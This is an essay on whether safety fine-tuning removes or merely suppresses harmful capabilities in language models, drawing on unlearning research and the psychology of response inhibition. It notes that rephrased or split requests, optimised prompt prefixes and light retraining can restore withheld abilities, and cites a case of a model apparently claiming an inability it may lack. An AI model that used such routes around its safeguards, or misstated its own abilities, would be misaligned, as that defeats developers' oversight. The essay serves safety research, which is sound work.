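# Does safety fine-tuning suppress unsafe capabilities or remove them? The comparison with inhibitory control

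## Safety fine-tuning and why it is compared with inhibition

Safety fine-tuning is further training that developers give a capable language model so that it declines harmful requests, such as requests for working malware or help with a weapon. The model usually refuses such requests afterward, but it is less clear whether the training has removed its ability to fulfil them or only stops it from using that ability. A few researchers have described the second possibility using the psychological term "inhibitory control", which means a person's ability to hold back a strong or habitual response in favour of a goal.

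The difference between suppressing a capability and removing it matters in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, finds that attacks on safeguards have become harder, but that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) after release, and its safeguards are easier to remove. Neither problem matters much if fine-tuning has removed the harmful capability, but if it has only suppressed it, much depends on how the suppression works and when it fails.

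### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are called weights, and training changes them. They stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the numbers the units compute as the network processes a particular piece of text, so they vary with the input. Researchers who study refusal sometimes intervene on the weights and sometimes on the activations.

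In pretraining, the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The resulting model has learned a lot but is not much use as an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, supplies George W. Bush and then continues into unrelated web text about gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives the same answer with the dates of his two terms, and stops.

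Fine-tuning is further training of this sort on a smaller, chosen set of data. It usually adjusts the same weights that were set in pretraining, and the procedure does not reserve a separate part of the network for the new behaviour. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) lists the methods developers commonly use to make models safe, and most of what follows concerns three of them.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example exchanges, shifting its predictions, token by token, towards the answers in the examples. For safety, some examples pair a harmful request with a polite refusal.

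Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people judging which of two answers is better. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then have the language model generate answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each score applies to a whole answer, and training on the scores teaches the language model what to avoid as well as what to produce.

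Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. It widens the gap in probability between the two answers relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. Lambert points out that the probability of both answers often falls, with the rejected answer's falling further. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability shifts to kinds of answers that the training data didn't cover, he notes.

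All of these methods target the model's outputs. None includes a step that finds and deletes specific knowledge, and developers try to preserve the model's general abilities. But fine-tuning still changes the weights, so it could damage a particular ability as a side effect.

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, sorts refusals by the reason the model gives. In a safety-based refusal, the model describes the request as harmful or otherwise disallowed. In an evidence-based refusal, it withholds an answer because, for instance, the image does not show enough to settle the question. A generic refusal gives no clear reason of either kind. The study counts any reply that commits to an answer as an attempted answer, even if the reply also contains the language of refusal. This rule is sensible because a model can apologise and then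 provide what was requested.

Safety fine-tuning aims to make a model refuse requests on safety grounds, but such a refusal is poor evidence of whether the model could have complied. A model that cannot write malware might decline in the same words as one that can write it well. Refusals show a model's disposition, which is what it tends to do in ordinary use, rather than its capability, which is what it can do under some input or after some small change to the model.

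### What inhibition means in people

Someone at dinner feels her phone buzz, starts to reach for it, and stops because her friend is talking. She is still able to answer it, and will probably pick it up if her friend leaves the table. Psychologists call this kind of stopping response inhibition, and they study it with tasks such as the stop-signal task, in which people have to cancel an action they were about to take. They distinguish it from cognitive inhibition, which means ignoring a distraction or keeping a thought out of mind. She may leave the phone alone but still be unable to stop wondering who called.

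On the usual account, she is also more likely to give in after a bad night's sleep, while busy with something else, or during a quarrel. The human case therefore offers a clean separation between having an ability and exercising it, and a list of circumstances in which restraint tends to fail. Both look useful for studying language models.

### The argument in four premises

Put as an argument, the comparison runs as follows.

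1. The harmful competence survives safety training.
2. A separable process holds it back.
3. That process can fail while the competence stays intact.
4. The conditions under which human inhibition fails show where to look for such failures in models.

The claim that a harmful competence survives safety training is about what the model can do, so counting refusals cannot establish it. Researchers would have to restore the harmful performance in a safety-trained model and show that they had not simply taught it afresh, which requires a comparison with a similar model that never had the competence. The training removed the competence if restoring it takes about as much effort as teaching it to the other model, and only suppressed it if restoring it takes much less.

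What Lambert calls the elicitation theory would make it unsurprising if unsafe capabilities survived safety fine-tuning. It says that the later stages of training mostly draw out abilities the pretrained model already had. *LIMA* proposes a stronger version, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which says that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. Lambert thinks this hypothesis is wrong and expects the elicitation theory to hold only for lighter training recipes. DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, took about 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining, and he reports that the computing used in this stage has grown a lot since. Both views are about how much later training adds, but a stage that adds very little could still destroy existing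 capabilities, so showing that unsafe ones survive requires separate evidence.

The claim that safety training creates a separable inhibitory process needs more evidence. A person who has stopped liking coffee has no urge to order it that she must restrain. Safety training might similarly make refusal the most likely continuation of a harmful request without creating a second process that suppresses compliance. To rule this out, researchers would need to find something in the weights or activations that they can weaken to stop refusals without harming the competence. Ideally, they would also find a different change that damages the competence but leaves refusal intact. Observing outputs will not be enough to establish this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, uses the term "interpretability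 gap" for the distance between what models do and what anyone understands about how they do it. Whether models have an inhibitory process is one of the questions within that gap.

To show that a model's restraint failed while its competence stayed intact, researchers would have to measure both under the same conditions. A model that stops refusing but gives useless instructions for the harmful task may just have become worse at everything, including refusing. Researchers would therefore have to grade the harmful answers for quality and test ordinary abilities at the same time. The rephrased requests in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* may be examples of this kind of failure. But a reworded request may also get through because nothing in the model detected that it was harmful, in which case the restraining process never started, rather than starting and then failing.

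The last premise makes the strongest claim, and the other three don't support it. A model could have an intact harmful capability and a separate process that restrains it, and that process could still fail for reasons that have no counterpart in people. Conditions that weaken inhibition in people, such as fatigue and stress, would be a guide to failures in models only if three requirements were met. The human findings would have to be sound. Researchers would have to define in advance what counts as fatigue or stress in a system that doesn't sleep and has no hormones, because otherwise almost any failure could be taken as confirmation. And models would have to fail more often under those conditions than under comparable ones, for example more often in a long, wearing conversation than in an equally long, bland one. On a weaker reading, the premise is only a suggestion about where to search,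 and it holds if looking where people fail turns up more failures than looking at random.

### Who has drawn the comparison

The comparison appears in scattered papers and is not an established research programme. These papers start from different human phenomena and use different methods, and most use the analogy only to introduce another topic. None of the papers discussed below sets out all four premises.

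Kim (2024), in *Nevermind*, comes close to stating the first three. Kim's example is Phineas Gage, the American railway foreman who survived an iron rod through the frontal lobe in 1848, seemingly kept his mental faculties, and lost his restraint. Kim argues that people have harmful thoughts and choose how to respond, so the capability for harm is present with a kind of filter over it. For Kim, the equivalent of this filter is software outside the model that checks or blocks its output. Safety fine-tuning, in Kim's analogy, is closer to Gage's injury than to inhibition. Kim likens changing the weights to a lobotomy, which prevents some outputs but also lowers general ability, and cites reported losses in reasoning performance of 4% to 33%.

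Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) open *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* by discussing impulse control, its basis in the prefrontal cortex, and things that can disrupt it, such as stress and brain injury. They model their method on studies that record brain activity while people perform a task. They gave six small models harmful and harmless instructions, recorded the activations, and examined how well the two sets separated. The sets separated in every model, more cleanly with nonlinear methods than with a linear one, though at different depths in different model families. They contrast this variety with the specialised areas of the human brain. Because the experiment compares kinds of instruction, it provides evidence about whether a model distinguishes harmful instructions from harmless ones, but only indirect evidence about whether anything holds a response back. They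 did not test stopping or vary anything like stress.

*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) draws an analogy with learned helplessness, the state in which an animal or person stops trying after repeated exposure to unpleasant events beyond its control. Lee proposes the term "learned incapacity" for a model that retains a latent ability but declares itself unable in certain domains. This analogy shares with inhibition the premise that the ability survives, but not the premise that something restrains it, since a helpless animal has given up. Lee expresses the tendency to refuse as a logistic function of A − C, where A is the pressure from alignment and C is the model's competence, so refusal becomes more likely as pressure increases relative to competence. Because competence is an input to the formula, the formula can't test Lee's assumption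 that competence survives. Lee also says that neither quantity corresponds to anything identified inside a model.

The evidence is one 86-turn conversation in Korean with one commercial model. The model readily analysed other companies, but when the subject was its own provider, it replied that the function was unavailable or that it could not see internal documents. The second reply may well have been true, so the conversation is weak evidence that the model was withholding an ability. Lee makes no claim about causes or about other models.

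Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) make the closest recent comparison in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*. They grouped recurring patterns of activation into 270 clusters, gave each a functional label, and compared the clusters' activity when a model refused harmful instructions and when it complied. A cluster they call "Legal-Moral Evaluation" was much more active during refusals, and one they call "Concrete Action Processing" was much more active during compliance. They conclude that a failed refusal is a "behavioural-control pathology" in which the model still represents the content as harmful but control over the response has shifted. This conclusion is nearly the same as the second and third premises combined. They also raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 38.3% to 98.6% by intervening on the clusters.

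That last result shows that intervening on the clusters can produce refusals, but not that the clusters normally restrain an intact capability. It also comes from Gemma2-2B, which the paper lists without the "IT" tag that marks the larger version as instruction-tuned, so it is unclear how much safety training the model had received. Sun and colleagues say they do not mean to imply biological equivalence.

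*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer, makes eight proposals, none of which concerns inhibitory control or refusal. They range from simulating whole brains to fine-tuning models on brain data. The paper does say that evolution shaped the brain to place strong constraints on human behaviour, and that engineers might transfer lessons from those constraints to AI.

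Some less closely related papers use the psychology of inhibition for other purposes. *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning* (2024) adapts a test in which infants keep reaching for a toy in its old hiding place after watching someone move it. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) gives models the flanker task, where the right response depends on the middle letter of a string. Accuracy was near perfect when the surrounding letters called for the same response and about 40–60% when they called for a different one, though the models may simply have had trouble with the concept of a middle letter.

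Two further papers tell a model not to mention something, much like the old instruction not to think of a white bear. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) varies the distracting text given with the instruction. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) finds that the forbidden concept can still be recovered from the model's internal states, less so than after an ordinary mention but far more than when it is never mentioned. In robotics and control, *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "inhibitory control" for a filter that checks a machine's next action and substitutes a safe one. In all of this work, the restraint comes from a prompt, a test or an external filter rather than from weights changed by safety training.

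## What would count as suppression and what as removal

To tell whether safety fine-tuning suppresses a harmful capability or removes it, researchers need a measurement that could support either answer. Two tests provide one. In a relearning test, researchers retrain a model on a little relevant data and measure how fast a missing capability returns. In a dissociation test, they put the model under some strain and check whether its refusals fail while it remains competent. Both tests depend on distinguishing what a model can do from what it tends to do.

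### Capability and disposition

More of a capability never makes a model worse at a task, whereas a disposition can be too strong or too weak. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use this difference to measure dispositions, which they call propensities. They start with a formula from educational testing that gives the chance of success as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the chance changes with ability, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. For a propensity, they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)), and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. The resulting curve is hill-shaped, with the ideal range between b₁ and b₂.

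One of their examples is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 is worth the most on average, but a model can miss it by being too cautious or too reckless, even if its arithmetic is good.

The tendency to refuse can likewise be too weak, so that the model helps with dangerous requests, or too strong, so that the model is useless. Google DeepMind's strategy paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), points out that a model could be perfectly harmless by refusing everything. Developers therefore try to adjust the model's disposition to refuse, by improving how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and stopping it from being too helpful with the harmful ones. A refusal earns the same reward in training whether or not the model could have complied, so the training target doesn't favour a model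 that lacks the capability over one that has it and refuses.

The paper calls the effect of this training "relatively shallow" compared with that of pretraining. It also recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities on versions of a model in which safeguards are not suppressing those capabilities. That advice makes sense only if safeguards can hide a capability without erasing it.

### Finding a capability inside the model

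Outputs are a poor guide to the capabilities of a model trained to withhold them. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, therefore define a capability by what happens inside the network. They split each input x into a part that identifies the task and a part, x_d, that holds the data for it. In "count the a's in banana", the data is "banana". A capability C corresponds to a function f_C that gives the right answer for each x_d. A model M with L layers has the capability if, for every input in the relevant domain, there is some layer l, no higher than L, at which

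Read_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d).

Read_l is a linear readout, a weighted sum of the activations at layer l. Researchers usually find the weights by training a small classifier, called a probe, on examples. They keep the probe simple because a powerful classifier might learn to do the counting itself.

Suppose a model works out the number of a's by its tenth layer and its later layers turn this number into a refusal. Under the definition, the model can count, though anyone who looked only at its output would conclude that it couldn't. Jain and colleagues call the later change a wrapper, meaning a small learned transformation g that sits on top of the intact capability, so that the model produces g(f_C(x_d)). They call a capability "revived" if the old performance comes back when they remove the wrapper or train the model to forget it.

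A claim that training removed a capability also has to specify for which inputs. An 8-bit adder, in their example, can add only numbers that fit in 8 bits. Similarly, a model may have a capability in English but lack it in another language.

Jain and colleagues call their definition idealized and don't expect every capability to satisfy it perfectly. It suits counting, where each input has one short answer. Malware can take many forms and run to hundreds of lines, and a model writes it one token at a time, so there is no single right answer to read off at one layer. For such capabilities, researchers need a measure that applies to the whole output.

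### The cost of restoring it

Comparing the cost of restoring a capability with that of teaching it afresh gives such a measure, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes roughly equal cost its "gold standard" for complete removal. (The paper uses "capability suppression" as an umbrella term that includes complete removal. In the narrower sense, suppression leaves the capability in place.) The standard can be written as a ratio:

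R = cost of restoring the capability ÷ cost of teaching it to a never-learned model.

A never-learned model is a comparison model trained without the data that teaches the capability. Suppose such a model needs 5,000 training steps to reach a certain score on a harmful task. If a safety-trained model reaches the same score in 50 steps, R is 50/5,000, or 0.01, and the safety training only suppressed the capability. If the safety-trained model needs 4,500 steps, R is 0.9, and very little that helps with the task has survived.

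Research on unlearning (training meant to delete particular knowledge from a finished model) already has a measure of this kind. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes an "Anamnesis Index" based on relearning time. A value near 1 indicates the unlearning worked, and a value far below 1 suggests some information remains.

The number of steps a model takes to relearn something means little unless it is compared with the number needed by a model that never learned it. In an experiment in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), an edit to a model's weights stopped it from producing a memorised secret. After one step of training on the secret, the model again gave it a probability above 0.90. But a short secret may be quick to teach to any model, and relearning it in one step would be much weaker evidence of suppression if a model that had never seen it needed three steps than if it needed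 a thousand. The better evidence that the secret had survived is that a probe could still identify it perfectly in the edited model.

The effort needed to recover a capability also depends on the training data. Fifty training steps on background text that never contained the secret left its probability below 0.0026. To compare two models, researchers must therefore use the same data and the same target score for both. The relevant measure for safety is the effort required by the easiest method anyone can find, and there may always be an easier one that nobody has tried.

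### Why relearning needs a control

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) identifies the lack of a reliable baseline as the main problem with timing how long a model takes to relearn something. The retraining may teach the model again what it was supposed to have forgotten.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that this can happen even when the retraining data excludes the test items. They trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 questions from a benchmark about fictitious authors that was created after the model. Its accuracy also rose on held-out questions about other authors, whom it could not have known about, because the questions shared patterns that revealed some of the answers. If they had retrained an unlearned model in the same way, they could have mistaken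 this improvement for the return of suppressed knowledge. Comparing it with a model that had never learned the material would have shown how much of the gain was new learning.

Prompts can also contain answers. Feng and colleagues examined an attack that had raised an unlearned model's score on a biology test to nearly 55% by putting an optimised string of 100 tokens in front of each question. They estimate that the string could hold about 1,500 bits of information, while encoding enough correct answers for that score would take about 1,430. The string could therefore have contained the answers, and a correct answer is not evidence of a capability when the prompt contains the solution.

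Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by splitting the facts into two sets. They retrain the model on one set, T, and test it on the other, V, chosen so that knowing T doesn't help the model guess V. If accuracy on V recovers, the information must already have been in the weights.

Deeb and Roger's definition of removal is stricter than the cost standard. It requires that I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where Y is the answer to a question, θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps in predicting another. For example, if unlearning completely removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the final weights would be no help in predicting the founding year. Deeb and Roger estimate how much information remains from the accuracy on V. High accuracy means that information remains, while accuracy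 near chance suggests that it probably doesn't.

The ratio can also exceed 1. *UNO* (2025), a study of unlearning in image generators, compares unlearned models with a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten class. After the same amount of relearning, every unlearned model trained on handwritten digits produced the forgotten class less often than the retrained one did, while every unlearned model trained on photographs of faces produced it more often.

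Removing a capability completely can't raise the ratio above 1, so a ratio above 1 must mean that the training also made relearning harder. Deeb and Roger note that some methods are designed to do this. The same effect could raise R from 0.01 to 0.9 without removing any of the capability. A low ratio, measured against a proper control, is therefore stronger evidence of suppression than a high ratio is of removal.

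### Three levels of forgetting

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) divides the possible results of unlearning into three levels. In behavioural suppression, the model no longer produces the material under ordinary prompts, though the knowledge may remain in its weights. In representation-level attenuation, the model's internal representation of the knowledge is weaker, but someone may still be able to recover part of it. In true forgetting, the model's outputs and internal representations are equivalent to those of a model trained from scratch without the data.

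*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) gives reason to doubt that these levels correspond neatly to values of R near 0, in the middle, and near 1. Kaleem trained small models on the birthplaces of invented people and built reference cases whose internal state was known. Some models had learned the facts, some had never seen them, and others had learned them and then gone through unlearning with their lower layers frozen, which guaranteed that the facts were still encoded in those layers.

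Probes and relearning could distinguish models that were hiding the facts from models that had never seen them, but asking questions could not. After ordinary unlearning, however, the two methods often gave conflicting results about how close a model was to true forgetting. In these cases, probes detected no more of the facts than in a never-taught model, but the unlearned model relearned them much faster than a never-taught model did.

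True forgetting is also a stricter standard than one based on retraining time. All of Kaleem's unlearned models gave the correct birthplace a far lower probability than a never-taught model did, and general damage to the models explained only part of the drop. A model that has never encountered a person would not be expected to rank that person's true birthplace especially low. So an unlearned model could in principle take as long to relearn a fact as a never-taught model takes to learn it, and still show signs of having been trained against a particular answer.

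### Dissociation under strain

The relearning test can show that a capability survived, but not when the model's restraint will fail. To learn that, researchers need to look for a dissociation, in which one function fails while another, measured under the same conditions, does not. They measure how often the model refuses harmful requests and how well it does on matched harmless tasks, with and without a strain such as a very long conversation or a second task done at the same time. If the harmful requests are for code that breaks into a system, the matched tasks might be ordinary programming problems of the same length and difficulty. Researchers grade harmless tasks instead of the harmful ones because a refusal gives them no answer to grade.

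Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and solves 80 of 100 matched tasks when it is not under strain. The table gives invented results for the same model under strain.

| Result under strain | Harmful requests refused | Matched tasks solved | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only refusal fails | 60 | 79 | Restraint gave way while competence held |
| Both fail | 60 | 30 | General deterioration is enough to explain the drop in refusals |
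| Only competence fails | 95 | 30 | Refusal does not depend on whatever the strain damaged |
| Neither fails | 94 | 80 | The model is robust to this strain, or the strain was too weak |

If only refusal fails, researchers can also grade the 40 harmful answers the model gave. If 32 of them work and the prompts didn't contain the solutions, the model clearly had the harmful competence. Restoring it took almost no effort, since no retraining was needed.

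Even then, the result doesn't prove that a separate process restrains the model. Refusal might just be easier to disrupt than competence, so that any strain affects it first. Finding another strain that disrupts only competence would count against this explanation. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of results a double dissociation and look for it in patients with different brain injuries for the same reason.

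A change in the refusal rate alone shows much less. In the table, refusals fall from 95 to 60 both when restraint fails by itself and when the whole model deteriorates. The model may also have become more compliant in general, which researchers could check by counting how often it refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues warn that the results of propensity tests often also reflect capability or refusal mechanisms when the situations vary in difficulty.

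An unchanged refusal rate is not conclusive either. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models can refuse about equally often while one is much closer to harmful behaviour than the other.

### Hard cases

**Knowledge a model can work out again.** Suppose training deletes a dangerous recipe from a model that still knows a lot of chemistry. The model might recover the recipe in 40 steps, while a model with the same chemistry that never saw the recipe might need 45, which makes R about 0.9. By that ratio, the training removed the recipe, yet the model is hardly any safer. To judge how dangerous the model is, a developer needs the number of steps it takes to recover the recipe, because R measures only what the training did.

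The denominator has another problem if the comparison model was never taught the recipe but can work it out unaided, because that model already has the capability. To measure whether the capability was removed, researchers would need a comparison model that also lacks knowledge of the relevant chemistry.

Deeb and Roger avoid such cases by testing only facts that are practically impossible to guess. They also filtered a benchmark of hazardous knowledge to exclude questions that depend on skill. This makes their test cleaner, but much of the harmful ability that safety training is meant to hold back is skill. Writing malware draws on the same knowledge as writing other software, and a developer can't remove all that knowledge without ruining the model.

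In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues asked three models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a probe to judge from a model's activations whether a proposed answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

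This isn't suppression, because nobody had trained the models to withhold the names of authors or spouses. It doesn't quite meet Jain and colleagues' definition either, which requires a readout that produces the answer from the question. This probe classified a supplied answer, which is closer to recognising a name than to recalling it. The models held information that could support a capability, but whether they had the capability depends on whether some prompt or small change would get them to use that information.

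Probes can also miss knowledge that a model still has. Deeb and Roger point out that probes recover little from models treated with one leading unlearning method, although people can still extract the knowledge with the right prompts. A probe works on the activations that a particular input produces, and information in the weights may not show up in those activations until the input changes.

A woman who spoke Portuguese until she was six may be unable to follow a sentence of it at forty. If she needs 300 hours of lessons to reach a level that takes other adults 1,000, her ratio is 0.3, so a good deal of the language must have survived in some form. But she isn't holding it back, because she still couldn't speak any Portuguese if she dropped every restraint.

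This case matters most for the comparison with inhibitory control because it shows that fast relearning is evidence that a trace of the knowledge remains, but not that any process is restraining it. Kaleem suggests that unlearned models may relearn quickly because their weights are still close to where they were when the models knew the facts, even though the activations no longer carry a linear signal. Such a model would be more like the lapsed speaker of Portuguese than like someone who hears her phone buzz and decides not to pick it up.

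### Two kinds or one scale?

Suppression and removal are two ends of a scale that measures how hard it is to restore a capability. Neither 0.2 nor 0.7 marks a boundary on that scale, but a developer may care a great deal about the difference between them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives a practical reason to think in degrees: a change that only makes a capability harder to restore still reduces risk, particularly when outsiders can't access the weights.

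Kaleem's models with frozen layers are the best argument that suppression and removal are two different kinds of change. In those models, the lower layers encode the facts exactly as before, and the changed layers above stop them from reaching the output. This looks like a difference in how the model works, which a low score on a scale of removal doesn't seem to capture. But whether a capability is blocked is a separate question from how much of it is left. A ratio of 0.3 could come from an intact capability that is blocked, or from a weakened one that isn't, like the woman's Portuguese. A capability could also be both weakened and blocked.

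So it seems best to treat a capability's survival as a matter of degree, and its restraint as a further question that is closer to yes or no. The degree of survival also depends on how it is measured. On a scale where 0 is a model never taught the facts and 1 is a model with the facts fully present, Kaleem's larger model scored between 0.01 and 0.11 after one unlearning method when measured by probes at one layer, and between 0.70 and 0.84 when measured by relearning. The relearning scores are less stable because the models at the two ends of the scale sometimes differ very little. Still, the gap is wide enough that "mostly removed" is not a finding unless the test is specified.

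## How people stop a response, and whether a refusal is like that

Fast relearning doesn't show what, if anything, holds a surviving capability back. Psychologists have a precise account of how people restrain themselves in one narrow case, when they have to cancel an action they have already started. The account distinguishes stopping too late from never starting to stop, and it gives formulas for how often each failure should occur. How much of it applies to language models depends on how closely a refusal resembles a cancelled action.

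### The stop-signal task

In the stop-signal task, a participant presses a left or right key as quickly as possible to match the direction of an arrow on a screen. On a minority of trials, usually a quarter, a stop signal comes shortly after the arrow, and the participant has to hold back the key press. The signal might be a tone, or a pair of crosses that replaces the arrow. The time between the arrow and the signal is called the stop-signal delay. Stopping is easy when the delay is very short and close to impossible when the key press is nearly complete by the time the signal comes.

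*A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) recommends adjusting the delay before the stop signal during the session. The software lengthens the delay, often by 50 milliseconds (ms), after each successful stop and shortens it after each failure. Participants then fail about half the time, however good they are at stopping, but they reach that rate at different delays.

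When a participant stops successfully, they never press the key, so researchers have no response to time. They have to infer the speed of stopping from the responses that participants fail to stop, which requires a model of how responding and stopping interact.

### The race between going and stopping

Logan and Cowan (1984) proposed the model that most researchers still use. The arrow starts a go process that ends in a key press, the stop signal starts a stop process that cancels it, and whichever finishes first determines the outcome. Let T_go be the time the go process takes, SSD the stop-signal delay, and T_stop the time the stop process takes, which is the stop-signal reaction time. A response escapes when

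T_go < SSD + T_stop.

Suppose a participant needs 200 ms to stop, and the signal comes 250 ms after the arrow. Her stop process finishes at 450 ms, so every key press that would have come before 450 ms escapes. If 40% of her ordinary key presses are that fast, she fails to stop on 40% of the trials with this delay. If the delay is only 150 ms, the stop process finishes at 350 ms and only her very fastest responses escape. (The example treats her stopping time as fixed, though it really varies from trial to trial.)

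She could also fail more often without stopping any more slowly. If practice made her key presses faster, more of them would come before the 450 ms mark. A failure rate alone therefore can't show whether the restraint is weak or the response is strong.

Researchers estimate the stopping time from how often a participant fails to stop, using what Verbruggen and colleagues call the integration method. Suppose the participant completes 200 trials without a stop signal and fails to stop on 40% of the trials with one. The researchers put the 200 ordinary response times in order and take the 80th fastest, because 80 is 40% of 200. If that response took 450 ms, the stop process must have finished at about 450 ms, and subtracting the 250 ms delay gives a stop-signal reaction time of 200 ms. When the delay varies, they subtract its average.

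Verbruggen and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unreliable if a person fails to stop on fewer than 25% or more than 75% of stop trials. Their simulations suggest that 50 stop trials per person can be enough under good conditions to compare groups, but may not be enough to measure an individual.

### When the stopping process never starts

A participant whose mind has wandered may not register the stop signal at all. Her stop process then never enters the race, and she responds however short the delay was. Psychologists call this a trigger failure. Writing P(TF) for its probability, the chance of a response on a stop trial becomes

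P(respond) = P(TF) + (1 − P(TF)) × P(T_go < SSD + T_stop).

If the participant in the example has trigger failures on 10% of stop trials, she responds on all of those and on 40% of the remaining 90%. Her total failure rate is 10% + (90% × 40%) = 46%.

The integration method can't detect this change. Researchers who saw a failure rate of 46% would take the 92nd fastest of her 200 responses instead of the 80th. If that response took 465 ms, they would estimate her stopping time at 215 ms, although it is still 200 ms. They would mistake her occasional failure to start stopping for slow stopping.

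Very short delays are one way to tell the two apart. If the signal appears together with the arrow, a working stop process should almost always win, so any responses that still escape are probably trigger failures. But a stable estimate can require an impractically large number of these trials. *A Bayesian approach for estimating the probability of trigger failures* (Matzke, Love and Heathcote, 2016) uses the timing of the escaped responses instead. If the stop process starts but loses, only responses fast enough to beat it escape, whereas if it never starts, slow responses escape too. A surplus of slow escaped responses therefore indicates trigger failures, and the paper's statistical model estimates how many there were.

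This distinction can change how researchers explain a clinical finding. People with schizophrenia tend to have long estimated stopping times, which many researchers had attributed to poor inhibition. Matzke, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Failures of cognitive control or attention?*, reanalysed two studies and estimated that trigger failures occurred on 17% to 18% of stop trials in patients and 7% to 10% in healthy participants. Patients' stop processes also seemed to start later, but not to run more slowly. Both results suggest a problem with noticing the signal more than with stopping. However, the studies included only 17 and 10 patients, and only one gave strong evidence of a group difference.

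The rate of trigger failures also varies widely between tasks and people. *Failing to attend versus failing to stop* (2022) found them on about 1% of stop trials in its own task and cites estimates of 4% to 18% for ordinary button pressing. *Reliability of triggering the stop process* (2025) found them in every participant, at rates from 2.5% to 45%. Participants with more trigger failures also had longer estimated stopping times.

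### How separate the two processes are

The race model assumes that the go and stop processes are independent in two senses. Context independence means the stop signal doesn't alter the go process, so responses on stop trials would take as long as on ordinary trials if nothing cancelled them. Stochastic independence means the speed of the go process on a given trial is unrelated to the speed of the stop process. Without context independence, researchers can't use ordinary response times to work out how long responses on stop trials would have taken without the stop signal.

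If both assumptions hold, the stop process should prevent slow responses but not fast ones, so the responses that still occur should be faster on average than ordinary responses. They should be fastest when the delay is short.

In *Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks*, Bissett, Jones and colleagues (2021) checked this in 14 datasets with 675 participants. They compared each escaped response with the same person's response on the ordinary trial just before it. At delays under 200 ms, the escaped responses were slower on average, which the race model does not allow. Trigger failures can't explain this either, because they leave the go process running alone, which produces responses of ordinary speed. One possible explanation is that going and stopping share a limited capacity.

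The effect was statistically clear in only 6 of the 25 individual conditions, but it was clear when Bissett and colleagues pooled them. In the datasets with an adjustable delay, about half the stop trials had delays of 200 ms or less. When the researchers excluded delays shorter than 200 ms, the estimated stopping time fell in 24 of the 25 conditions.

Other studies disagree about how common the problem is. *Proactively Adjusting Stopping* (2023) ran four checks, including the one Bissett and colleagues used, and found no violation in its sample. *Design issues and solutions for stop-signal data* (2021) found that 6.2% of 8,464 American adolescents had escaped responses that were slower than their ordinary ones, though that comparison detects only severe violations.

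It is also unclear which kind of independence fails. *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm* (Colonius, Jahansa and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that slow escaped responses can occur even when the stop signal leaves the go process unchanged, if the finishing times of the go and stop processes are statistically related.

People who argue for comparing refusal with inhibition often assume that humans have a stopping process separate from the action it stops. In the best-studied example of human stopping, that separation is an assumption of the model used to explain it, and it is doubtful at short delays. So if a language model's refusals turned out not to be fully separate from its capabilities, that alone would not make it unlike a person.

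### Other tests of restraint

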